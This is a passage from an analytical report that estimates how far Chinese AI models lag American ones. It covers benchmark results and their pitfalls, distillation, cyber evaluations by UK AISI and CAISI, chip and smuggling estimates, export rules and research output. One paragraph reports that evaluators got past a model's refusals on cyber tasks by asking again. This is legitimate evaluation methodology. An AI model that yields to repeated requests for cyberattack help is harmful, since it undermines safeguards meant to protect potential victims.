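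Other analysts agree on the direction of the effect. Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate for open models may be too short, partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. It suspects that their developers train harder for the public ones. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) also considers public benchmarks easier to overfit, meaning that a developer can raise the score without a matching gain in ability. Lambert builds and advocates for open models, so this judgement goes against his own interest. He mentions complaints that Alibaba had overfitted its Qwen 3.5 model, though he thinks faults in Alibaba's own service may have caused some of the odd behaviour.

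SemiAnalysis found that Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on its own selection of benchmarks, but its staff still preferred Fable for daily work. It says this is because Anthropic has built better software around its model and because developers can raise their scores on public benchmarks by creating practice tasks that closely resemble the tests. Only the second reason bears on the capability gap.

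### Strong in coding, weaker in cyber

In July 2026, Kimi K3 looked level with the American frontier in some rankings and far behind it in others. Axios reported that on Arena it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites and finished ahead of Opus 4.8 in the general text ranking. scaling01 also placed it at the frontier, alongside Fable 5, in writing efficient code for AI chips.

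A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published very different results for cyber skills. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the average of the leading American models as 76%. K3 did not achieve the benchmark's most severe outcome on any task, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models completed it in six or seven.

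The assessment gives no lag in months, and the score gap may make K3 look further behind than it was. CAISI had recently measured Opus 4.8 at 38% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 at 41%. Opus 4.8 was seven weeks older than K3 and only six points ahead of it, while GPT-5.5 was twelve weeks older and nine points ahead. The comparison is rough, because the same model, GLM-5.2, scored 21% in CAISI's report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. UK AISI and CAISI also called their results preliminary. They could run only some of their tests on K3 and estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

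UK AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months for open models combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI puts less weight on the second result because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model can also stall on a simulated network because it lacks either cyber skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

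For most of 2025, UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so the gap in cyber skills appears to have narrowed. However, GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest advances UK AISI had seen.

Later estimates fall in the same range or slightly above it. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reported in October that GLM-5.3 led the open models on Epoch AI's cyber version of the ECI, with a score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research estimated that open models were 5.7 months behind, in a study described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

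Anthropic's researchers seemed to imply a shorter lag in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). They wrote in September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, that models similar to it "have now arrived". They meant that GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work unaided, which is a weaker claim than saying it scores as well. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai, and the article contrasts GLM-5.3's weak safeguards with Claude's.

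The domain tested also affects the lag outside cyber. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a seven-month lag for open models on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. A combined score can also move when Chinese models advance in a single field. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the score gap measured by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, after GLM-5.2 topped a ranking for agentic coding. CAISI used a broader set of tests and found the same model six months behind.

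### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could explain why a model does better on benchmarks than in general use. The model improves most on questions like the ones its developer asked the stronger model. If those questions resemble popular benchmarks, its benchmark scores will rise more than its other abilities. It also learns little from questions the stronger model refuses to answer.

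Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder suggests that distillation would fit K3's uneven results, because Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced cyberattack help. K3 could have learned programming and general knowledge from Claude's answers, but not much about cyberattacks. The article contains no reply from Moonshot and gives no evidence for the accusation beyond the pattern of scores.

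That pattern is weak evidence. K3 also did poorly on FrontierMath, and a cyber filter would not have stopped Moonshot from collecting answers about mathematics. Anthropic also released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable 5 in the last stages of training at most. It could have distilled older Claude models for longer. Anthropic says it has repeatedly traced distillation attempts to Chinese companies, but scaling01 notes that outsiders don't know how large those attempts were or how much they helped.

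scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the speed of progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, leading Chinese companies have improved faster than American ones since the autumn of 2025, despite having less computing power. Distillation is one possible reason. But imitators can also see which approaches have worked, and Chinese developers may have trained specifically for the skills in the index. scaling01 had also picked the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, which would exaggerate the trend.

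Others give distillation less weight. Lambert thinks it probably explains much of how open models have kept up so far, but that it matters less as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers the simpler explanation that Z.ai got its results because it has worked on such models for longer than almost anyone and is very good at it. American countermeasures may help settle the question. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers in November 2026. If distillation has been important, Chinese progress should slow when American models become harder to access, although tighter chip controls could have the same effect.

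### Budgets, prompts and safeguards

Even when testers use the same tasks, their results depend on how they run the models. The largest measured effect comes from the token budget, the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a model may read and write during a task. Lyptus Research measured the longest cyber task each model was likely to complete, based on how long the task would take a human. The Decoder reports that raising the budget from two million to ten million tokens increased GPT-5.3 Codex's result from 3.1 hours to 10.5. In the same study, the best models' results had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that pace, the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is more than most estimates of China's lag.

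CAISI gives every model the same budget on a given benchmark, but using that budget costs more with some models than with others. UK AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. For the price of one Opus attempt, a user could run V4 about 70 times. A test that spent the same amount of money on each model would probably show a shorter lag for Chinese models, at least on tasks where repeated attempts help.

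Testers also choose the agent, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results. CAISI uses the same simple agent for all models, which is fair in one sense but removes any advantage a company gains from building its own. CAISI says its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its agent, prompts and budgets.

Scores from different testers are therefore risky to combine. On ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark's organisers scored Opus 4.6 at about 69% and GPT-5.5 at 85%, each about six points above CAISI's figure. CAISI averages the tasks differently. Comparing CAISI's 46% for V4 with the organisers' scores for the American models would add about six points to the gap.

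Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect scores. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that tells the model how to lay out its answer. The model scored 5 to 10% lower without it. The best models all score above 95% on these contests, so leaving out the prompt would have created a gap larger than any real difference between them.

CAISI and UK AISI tested the American models without their outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, but tested the Chinese models as released. Removing safeguards is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, because refusals would otherwise count as failures. Testing the Chinese models as released probably had little effect on their scores. GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals, and UK AISI got past V4's occasional refusals by asking again. But ordinary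 customers cannot use the American models without these safeguards, so for them the cyber gap is smaller than the gap in the published scores.

UK AISI says its set-up probably underestimates the open models' capabilities slightly, because the institute made no special effort to get their best performance.

### The case against CAISI

Critics of CAISI first point to its ties to the US government. NIST, its parent agency, says that CAISI evaluates Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan and is part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI is also the US government's main contact for AI companies that want to collaborate on testing, so it works closely with the US developers whose models it compares with Chinese ones.

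A second objection is that unpublished (held-out) tests such as PortBench are unfair to open-weight models, whose developers can't prepare for them. Critics made this argument in a popular discussion on the technology forum Hacker News that called the V4 evaluation a "hit piece", according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). The argument is weak because held-out tests are meant to prevent preparation, and American developers should not have seen the tasks either. A better objection is that outsiders can't check whether American developers saw the tasks, whether the tasks are well made, or whether CAISI graded them correctly. In May, CAISI promised to publish a detailed description of PortBench.

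CAISI's main answer is that it chose its benchmarks in advance. It also used the settings that DeepSeek and Z.ai recommend, and it reproduced some of both companies' published scores to check that it was running their models properly. Some of its reported findings favour the Chinese side, including that V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

The best support for CAISI's results comes from other testers. The 17-benchmark comparison found a similar lag on private tests that CAISI does not run. In separate tests, UK AISI measured a four-month lag for GLM-5.2 on short cyber tasks, the same lag CAISI found for cyber skills overall. Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together, so their results are not fully independent, but the agreement makes a deliberately skewed result less likely.

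The third objection is that CAISI's May chart shows the United States pulling away, whereas the Artificial Analysis index, as The Decoder points out, shows a fairly constant gap. Other evidence is mixed. The 17-benchmark comparison found that the lag had grown since January 2025 on both public and private tests. In July, scaling01 fitted trends that put Chinese models on course to overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but showed them not catching up at all on the ECI. CAISI's own estimate then fell from eight months for V4 to six for GLM-5.2. The critics are right that a widening gap is not established, but a constant gap could be eight months or four, so this objection does not count against CAISI's figure for V4.

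### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of these tests can miss models that developers have finished but not released. If both countries' companies took equally long to release their models, the lag would be the same with or without the unreleased ones. Otherwise:

lag between finished models = lag between released models + US delay − Chinese delay

The time American companies take to release a model after finishing it varies a great deal. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. If Anthropic finished Mythos Preview in mid-February 2026, as SemiAnalysis assumes, the public waited 114 days to use Fable 5. Fable 5 is probably a smaller model derived from Mythos Preview, so this is not quite the delay for a single model.

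Kimi K3's public lag is about five months. If American companies take one month longer than Chinese ones to release a finished model, which is scaling01's guess for the effect of safety testing, the lag between finished models is about six months. If the American delay is 114 days, based on Mythos Preview, and the Chinese delay is one month, the lag is nearly eight months. The second case is less likely because Anthropic held Mythos Preview back for unusual reasons.

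The lead of a withheld model such as Mythos Preview can also vary by benchmark. When CAISI tested it for the GLM-5.2 report, it scored 57% on ExploitBench, well above GPT-5.5's 41%. But the two were almost level on PortBench, at 80% and 78%, and GPT-5.5 did better on CAISI's other cyber benchmark. Including Mythos Preview would have widened the score gap considerably on ExploitBench but hardly at all on PortBench.

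scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI score at 161 and projected that a Chinese model would reach that level around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The 90% range runs from late December 2026 to June 2027. The projected 11-month wait is about twice K3's backward-looking lag, mainly because Mythos Preview was far ahead of the models K3 had matched.

Very little is known about unreleased Chinese models. The nearest evidence comes from the closed models Alibaba sells through its own servers. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 and a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, both slightly below the open-weight Kimi K2.6 at 151.6. So closed Chinese models were no better than open ones at that point, though Alibaba could have had something stronger in-house. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights within 11 days of announcing it, so it was evidently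 not holding that model back for long. The date K3 was finished is not public, so the Chinese delay in the formula is a guess.

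## Compute: chips, data centres and training runs

Analysts can estimate how much computing power a company had for building its models, including unreleased ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest national shares, from October 2026. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

Other estimates of China's share run from 5% to 39%. The lowest comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts chips Chinese companies own. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures the same ownership data in electrical power and gets 11%. An earlier Epoch AI count of large chip clusters put China at 15%. The highest figure comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry. Qian and Liu (2025),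 in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, cite its claim that China has 39% of global "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31%.

| Estimate | What it counts | Date | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, imports | Chips by the country they ended up in | Since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Epoch AI, owners | Chips by owner, without smuggled ones | End of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% |
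| Europe 2031 | The ownership data, in gigawatts | Undated | not given | about 11% |
| Epoch AI, clusters | Known large clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| CAICT, cited by Qian and Liu | "Intelligent computing" | Unclear | 31% | 39% |

Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, the conversion divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Peak speed ignores memory, networking and software, so the unit probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips. Measuring in gigawatts overstates it more, because these chips need more electricity for the same work. That is probably why China's share doubles in the Europe 2031 figure.

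### Sales records and Huawei's output

Most counts of AI chips start from sales. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei. Epoch AI estimates sales from financial reports and company disclosures, then divides the chips among owners using capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own data on large data centres. The error is moderate for a big American owner such as Google, which Epoch AI estimates has almost 4 million H100 equivalents in chips of its own design, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million.

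The count excludes smaller Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Biren. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that together they produced about half as much compute as Huawei in 2025, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025). The count also measures ownership, not use. Most frontier developers rent their chips, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*.

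Analysts estimate Huawei's chip production from its supplies. The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year: 750,000 with slower ordinary memory, 430,000 with stockpiled or previously smuggled foreign HBM, 240,000 with Chinese HBM and 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM. The total equals 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. At the extremes of the error ranges, that percentage reaches 6%.

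Analysts disagree by more than that. The Institute for Progress collected five estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, ranging from about 150,000 to 550,000 H100e. For 2026, SemiAnalysis had forecast a fall to about 235,000 and Bloomberg a rise to about 600,000. Epoch AI's later figure is well above both, probably in part because Huawei designed a chip that doesn't need HBM. By any of these estimates, Huawei's output is still a few percent of Nvidia's, so the uncertainty hardly affects the US-China ratio.

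Huawei's chips deliver less usable computing power than they are rated for. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI attributes the problem to unstable and poorly documented software. It expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for several more years.

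### Imports, smuggled chips and rented capacity

Customs records capture legal imports, including Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip for the Chinese market. China bought H20s with the computing power of about 220,000 H100 equivalents before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025. But two countries can record the same trade differently. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

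Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and scales the total up for undetected cases. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of the trade but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each probably handles. The two methods give 530,000 and 700,000 H100e. The combined estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI compute, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

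That range may still be too narrow. Epoch AI averages random draws from the two methods, which reduces the uncertainty if their errors are unrelated. But both methods use several of the same smuggling cases, so their errors may be related.

Other estimates agree, though they share some of the same material. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 alone, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate into 2025 and reached a running total of 452,000 H100e, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its count of sellers. Procurement records are firmer evidence, but they document very few chips. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025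 and January 2026.

Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, which American rules generally allow. The estimates above don't count this capacity towards China's total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that there are no limits per customer and that cloud companies don't publish the amounts rented. Rented compute is the only item without even a rough error range, and counting it can only raise estimates of China's access to compute.

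Adding smuggled chips brings the two main Epoch AI estimates closer together. The smuggled chips, 660,000 H100e, are about 3% of the world's stock. Together with the 5% that Chinese companies acquired openly, they bring the total to roughly 8% at the end of 2025, compared with 10% in the import data.

### Data centres

Analysts can also estimate roughly how many chips a data centre can run by using satellite images, which show cooling equipment and substations, and permits, which often state the power supply. This works best for large new sites in countries that publish permits.

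Coverage of China is poor. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, who used Epoch AI's cluster data up to July 2025, treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. They left China out of their chart of planned clusters for lack of information. The cluster count still gives China a 15% share, three times its share in the ownership data. The database can miss American chips too, so it may overstate China's share even if it undercounts Chinese compute. The cluster count is also older than the ownership data, and China's share has fallen over time.

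Individual sites help show the largest training run a country could attempt in one place. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses Huawei's own Ascend chips, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a view from the research organisation RAND that the American advantage across clusters as a whole could be as much as tenfold. Epoch AI's import shares imply an advantage of about sevenfold.

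### Where CAICT's 39% comes from

CAICT's category is much broader than the chips in Epoch AI's counts, and the 39% figure may be old. Qian and Liu date their source to 2024, but their link leads to an English translation of CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), which describes 2020, two years before ChatGPT. That edition puts all computing power in mainland China at 135 exaflops (10¹⁸ operations per second) and classes just over 40% of this as "intelligent", meaning suited to AI. CAICT has since issued newer editions, such as the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)*, so the 39% could come from one of those.

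Chinese figures for intelligent computing also depend heavily on definitions. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reports the industry ministry's total for the end of 2024 as 90 EFLOPS. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur published 725 EFLOPS for the same year, according to the journalist Gu. The most likely reason for the eightfold difference is the number format. An H100 performs about 15 times as many 16-bit operations per second as ordinary 32-bit ones. Tao says that the official figure for June 2025, 788 EFLOPS, is in 16-bit operations. The ministry's 2024 figure appears to be in 32-bit operations. Measuring a country's share in 32-bit operations understates the contribution of specialised AI chips, most of which American companies own.

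Whatever its exact origin, the 39% figure can't be China's share of today's AI chips. Google's 5 million H100e are about a quarter of the world total, which puts the total at about 20 million at the end of 2025. A 39% share would be 7.8 million. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the National Data Administration's figure for China at the end of 2025 as 1,590 EFLOPS. If those are 16-bit operations, they equal about 1.6 million H100e, or 8% of the world total.

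China's official total is the best independent check on Epoch AI's compute shares, because a Chinese agency has no obvious reason to understate Chinese capacity. But the check is imperfect. The total doubled in six months, which suggests either very fast construction or a wider definition of capacity.

### The compute behind a single model

A country's share of AI compute doesn't show how much went into any one model. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most of the world's AI chips are used outside frontier labs. Even at a single developer, the final training run may use only a small part of the compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research rather than for training or serving its public models.

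When a developer publishes the details, the calculation for one model is simple:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion parameters for each token (its "active" parameters), and Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, which gives 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. When a developer doesn't publish these numbers, analysts can multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the fraction of peak speed they probably achieved, though each of these figures may be a guess.

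Epoch AI labels its estimates "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", and leaves a model's estimate blank when it has too little information. The scores below are from the January 2026 edition of its ECI.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Jan 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.3 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
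| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Jul 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open-weight) | Aug 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.1 |

Chinese open-weight models mostly get one of the two better labels, because anyone can count their parameters. The leading American models usually get "Speculative" at best, and Epoch AI gives no figure for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Opus 4. Any ratio between the two countries therefore includes the error in the American estimates.

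### From a compute ratio to a lag

Suppose that the effective compute of the best American model grows by a factor g each year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so g covers both bigger training runs and better methods. If the best Chinese model has 1/R of today's American level, the lag L is the time the American frontier took to grow by a factor of R:

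g^L = R, so L = ln(R) / ln(g)

The ratio R of GPT-5's training compute to Kimi K2 Thinking's is 6.6 × 10²⁵ / 4.2 × 10²⁴, or 15.7. A common assumption is that training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which gives an annual growth factor g of 12. The lag is then ln R / ln g = 2.75 / 2.48 = 1.11 years, or 13 months. At this growth rate, each doubling of R adds 3.3 months.

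Slower growth makes the lag longer. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. With the same threefold gain from algorithms, g is 7.5 and the lag is 16 months. Stanford HAI puts growth in AI computing power at 3.3 times a year since 2022, which gives a lag of 14 months. Both rates describe chips in general. The computing power used in individual training runs can grow faster if developers put a larger share of their chips into one run.

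Epoch AI's model estimates allow a more direct calculation and show that the 13-month figure is inconsistent, because it combines the growth rate from Grok 4 with the smaller compute ratio from GPT-5. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the compute used in the largest runs did grow about 3.9 times a year. But Grok 4 used 119 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking, and using Grok 4 for both the rate and the ratio gives a lag of 23 months. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, growth was only 1.6 times a year, and using GPT-5 for both gives 21 months.

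The formula counts back from GPT-5's release, but Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking three months later. Counting back from that later date raises even the lowest of these estimates to 16 months.

### Why the formula overshoots

The measured lag was less than half of that. Kimi K2 Thinking scores between Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on the ECI. Both came out about seven months before it, which is also Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models since 2023. If the formula had been right, Kimi K2 Thinking would have matched the American models on sale in mid-2024. The best of those on the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 15 points lower than Kimi K2 Thinking.

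At g = 12, the nine-month discrepancy corresponds to a factor of about seven in effective compute, so either one part of the calculation must be wrong by that much or several parts must be wrong by smaller amounts.

Errors in the compute estimates can probably explain some of the discrepancy. If OpenAI used a third of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, the lag shrinks by 5.3 months. To remove the whole discrepancy, GPT-5 would have to have used less than half as much compute as GPT-4, which seems unlikely for a flagship released more than two years later. An error in the estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking would have to be equally large, and that model's size is public. A faster growth rate can't remove the discrepancy either, because g would have to be above 100 for the formula to give seven months.

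Chinese developers may use compute more efficiently than the formula assumes. Kimi K2 Thinking, released ten months after DeepSeek R1, used about as much compute and scored almost six points higher, so Chinese models improved quickly without larger training runs. Qwen3-235B-Thinking also beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by more than five points at nearly equal compute. That comparison favours Alibaba, because OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run cheaply on a single chip and had much stronger models. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a sevenfold advantage would put Moonshot almost two years ahead of OpenAI in efficiency, but no other evidence suggests a lead that large.

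Chinese developers can reduce the compute they need by copying. When a model is distilled from a stronger one, its compute total doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger model. Developers who imitate methods that worked elsewhere also need fewer experiments of their own. The compute figures can't show how much of the saving came from copying and how much from Chinese engineers' own improvements.

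Diminishing returns explain less than they seem to. If each tenfold increase in compute adds fewer points than the one before, the score gap shrinks but the lag doesn't, because the formula depends only on when American models passed a given level of effective compute. The formula fails if extra compute stops helping at all, or if developers use it badly. Grok 4 may be an example of badly used compute, since it used almost eight times as much as GPT-5 and scored lower, although both compute figures are speculative.

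My reading would put the largest share on copying and efficiency together, with errors in the GPT-5 figure second.

Using the national shares instead gives a ratio of about seven and a lag of 9.5 months, which is closer to the measured lag. The closer match is probably a coincidence, since those shares describe a stock of chips mostly used for other work.

### How the export rules change the forecast

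American policy on chip sales to China reversed twice within a year. In April 2025 Washington began requiring licences for the H20, and by August it was allowing sales again. On 8 December it announced it would also allow the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for sale to China. The Commerce Department issued the detailed rule on 13 January 2026, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*.

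The Institute for Progress, which argues for strict controls, published two sets of scenarios for 2026 before the decision. The first covered the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips that President Trump later declined to approve. The second, in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), covered the H200. The table converts the institute's ratios into months at g = 12.

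| Scenario for 2026 | US compute relative to China's | Implied lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 | 17 |
| No exports, 4% of US chips smuggled | 11 to 12 | 12 |
| B30A, conservative exports | 3.3 to 4.0 | 6 to 7 |
| B30A, baseline exports | 1.7 to 2.4 | 3 to 4 |
| B30A and rival US chips, aggressive exports | 0.9 to 1.6 | 0 to 2 |
| H200, no exports | 21 to 49 | 15 to 19 |
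| H200, unlimited exports | 1.2 to 6.7 | 1 to 9 |

The differences between rows are more reliable than the number of months in each row, because the formula gave too high a figure for Kimi K2 Thinking. The ratios cover only chips made in 2026 and exclude those each country already had. The range without H200 exports is wide because the ratio depends on the number format. It is 21 if American developers use Blackwell chips in 8-bit arithmetic and 49 if they can use 4-bit arithmetic, which the H200 doesn't support.

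Smuggling 4% of American chips into China cuts the ratio from 31 to about 12, because China's own output is so small. The figure of 31, which assumes no exports or smuggling, is also sensitive to Huawei's output. Using Epoch AI's later estimates for Huawei and Nvidia, while keeping the Institute for Progress's other assumptions, lowers it to about 21 and shortens the implied lag by two months.

Supporters of sales dispute how much the H200 matters. Nvidia, which lobbied for the B30A, advertises its Blackwell chips as 30 times better than the H200 at running models, and ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) makes a similar point about the H200's age. The Institute for Progress replies that Nvidia compared the best case for one chip with the worst case for the other. It estimates that a Chinese developer could use H200s to match an American training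 cluster for about 50% more money. This cost comparison is more relevant to forecasting capability, since a developer can make up for slower chips by buying more.

ITIF also argues that a ban helps Huawei by leaving it the Chinese market. In the short run, the production data favour the Institute for Progress's view, because a shortage of memory limits Huawei's output however many customers it has. ITIF's argument is stronger over several years. Epoch AI thinks that Chinese developers who have to use Huawei chips could help improve Huawei's software, much as American developers did for Nvidia.

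The number of chips China buys matters more than whether the US permits the sales. The Carnegie Endowment distinguishes between a few hundred thousand H200s and several million, and cites an Institute for Progress estimate that China would buy more than 2 million in a year without restrictions. An H200 has the same processor as an H100, so 2 million of them would roughly equal all the AI compute China had at the end of 2025. In the formula, doubling China's compute would shorten the lag by 3.3 months. But the Chinese government may not let companies buy that many. A month after the US allowed H20 sales to resume, it told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia's products.

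Without large imports, the compute ratio should grow. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to be around 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese HBM, compared with just under 4% in 2026, when it could still draw on foreign stockpiles. A fourfold rise in the ratio would add almost seven months to the lag in the formula. Smuggled memory, rented chips and further copying would all reduce the added lag, and a rise in Chinese memory production could begin to reverse it by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, still less than Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

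## Publications, patents and researchers

Researchers in China publish more than twice as many AI papers as researchers in the United States, and China's patent office grants about six times as many AI patents. When analysts weight papers and patents by citations, China's lead shrinks or the United States moves ahead. The newest figures on papers and patents, which Stanford HAI published in April 2026, cover 2024, so they end just before DeepSeek released R1.

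### How a paper becomes an AI paper

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026*, draws on the computer science papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works. The researchers ran a program over the titles and abstracts to find AI topics from a list of 2,369, according to the report's appendix. The program looks for direct mentions of each topic, then for related words, and finally drops topics that don't fit the rest of the paper.

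The result for 2024 is about 258,000 AI papers, or 41% of all computer science papers. The count leaves out AI research that OpenAlex files under other subjects, such as medicine. Only about 34,000 of the papers (13%) concern generative AI, the field that produced the models compared in earlier sections, so a country could lead the total with papers on image recognition alone.

Stanford HAI counts only English-language papers, which understates China's output. This probably has little effect on comparisons of leading research, because the main Chinese developers describe their models in English. The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, also relies on the OpenAlex catalogue, so any gaps in the catalogue affect both reports and neither publication count is an independent check on the other.

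### Dividing papers between countries

Stanford HAI counts a paper once for every country where an author works, so a paper with two authors in the United States and one in China adds one to each country's total. Fractional counting would instead credit two-thirds of the paper to the United States and one-third to China.

Full counting, which credits each country with every joint paper, slightly favours the smaller producer. Suppose researchers in China write 180 papers on their own, researchers in the United States write 80, and the two groups write 20 together. Full counting gives 200 to 100, a ratio of 2. Splitting the joint papers equally gives 190 to 90, a ratio of 2.1. Under both methods, a Chinese citizen working at Stanford adds to the American total.

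Missing data make each country's share of AI papers uncertain. For 2024, Stanford HAI attributes 17.8% of AI papers to China, 11.1% to Europe, 7.6% to India and 7.3% to the United States, but it could not assign 39.3% to any country. If the unassigned papers divide in the same way as the rest, China's share is about 29% and the American share about 12%, but nobody knows whether they do. Stanford HAI thinks the unassigned share jumped in 2024 because the catalogue's data changed. The missing data could explain all of the three-percentage-point fall in the American share that year.

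Raw counts can mislead. India ranks just above the United States, but few people would take that as a sign that India builds better models.

Press reports add another source of error. In its article on the 2026 edition, The Next Web reported that China had 23.2% of publications and 69.7% of patent filings. The edition itself lists 17.8% of publications and 74.2% of patent grants. The 69.7% matches the previous year's edition, which covered 2023, and the 23.2% probably comes from there too.

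### The most-cited papers

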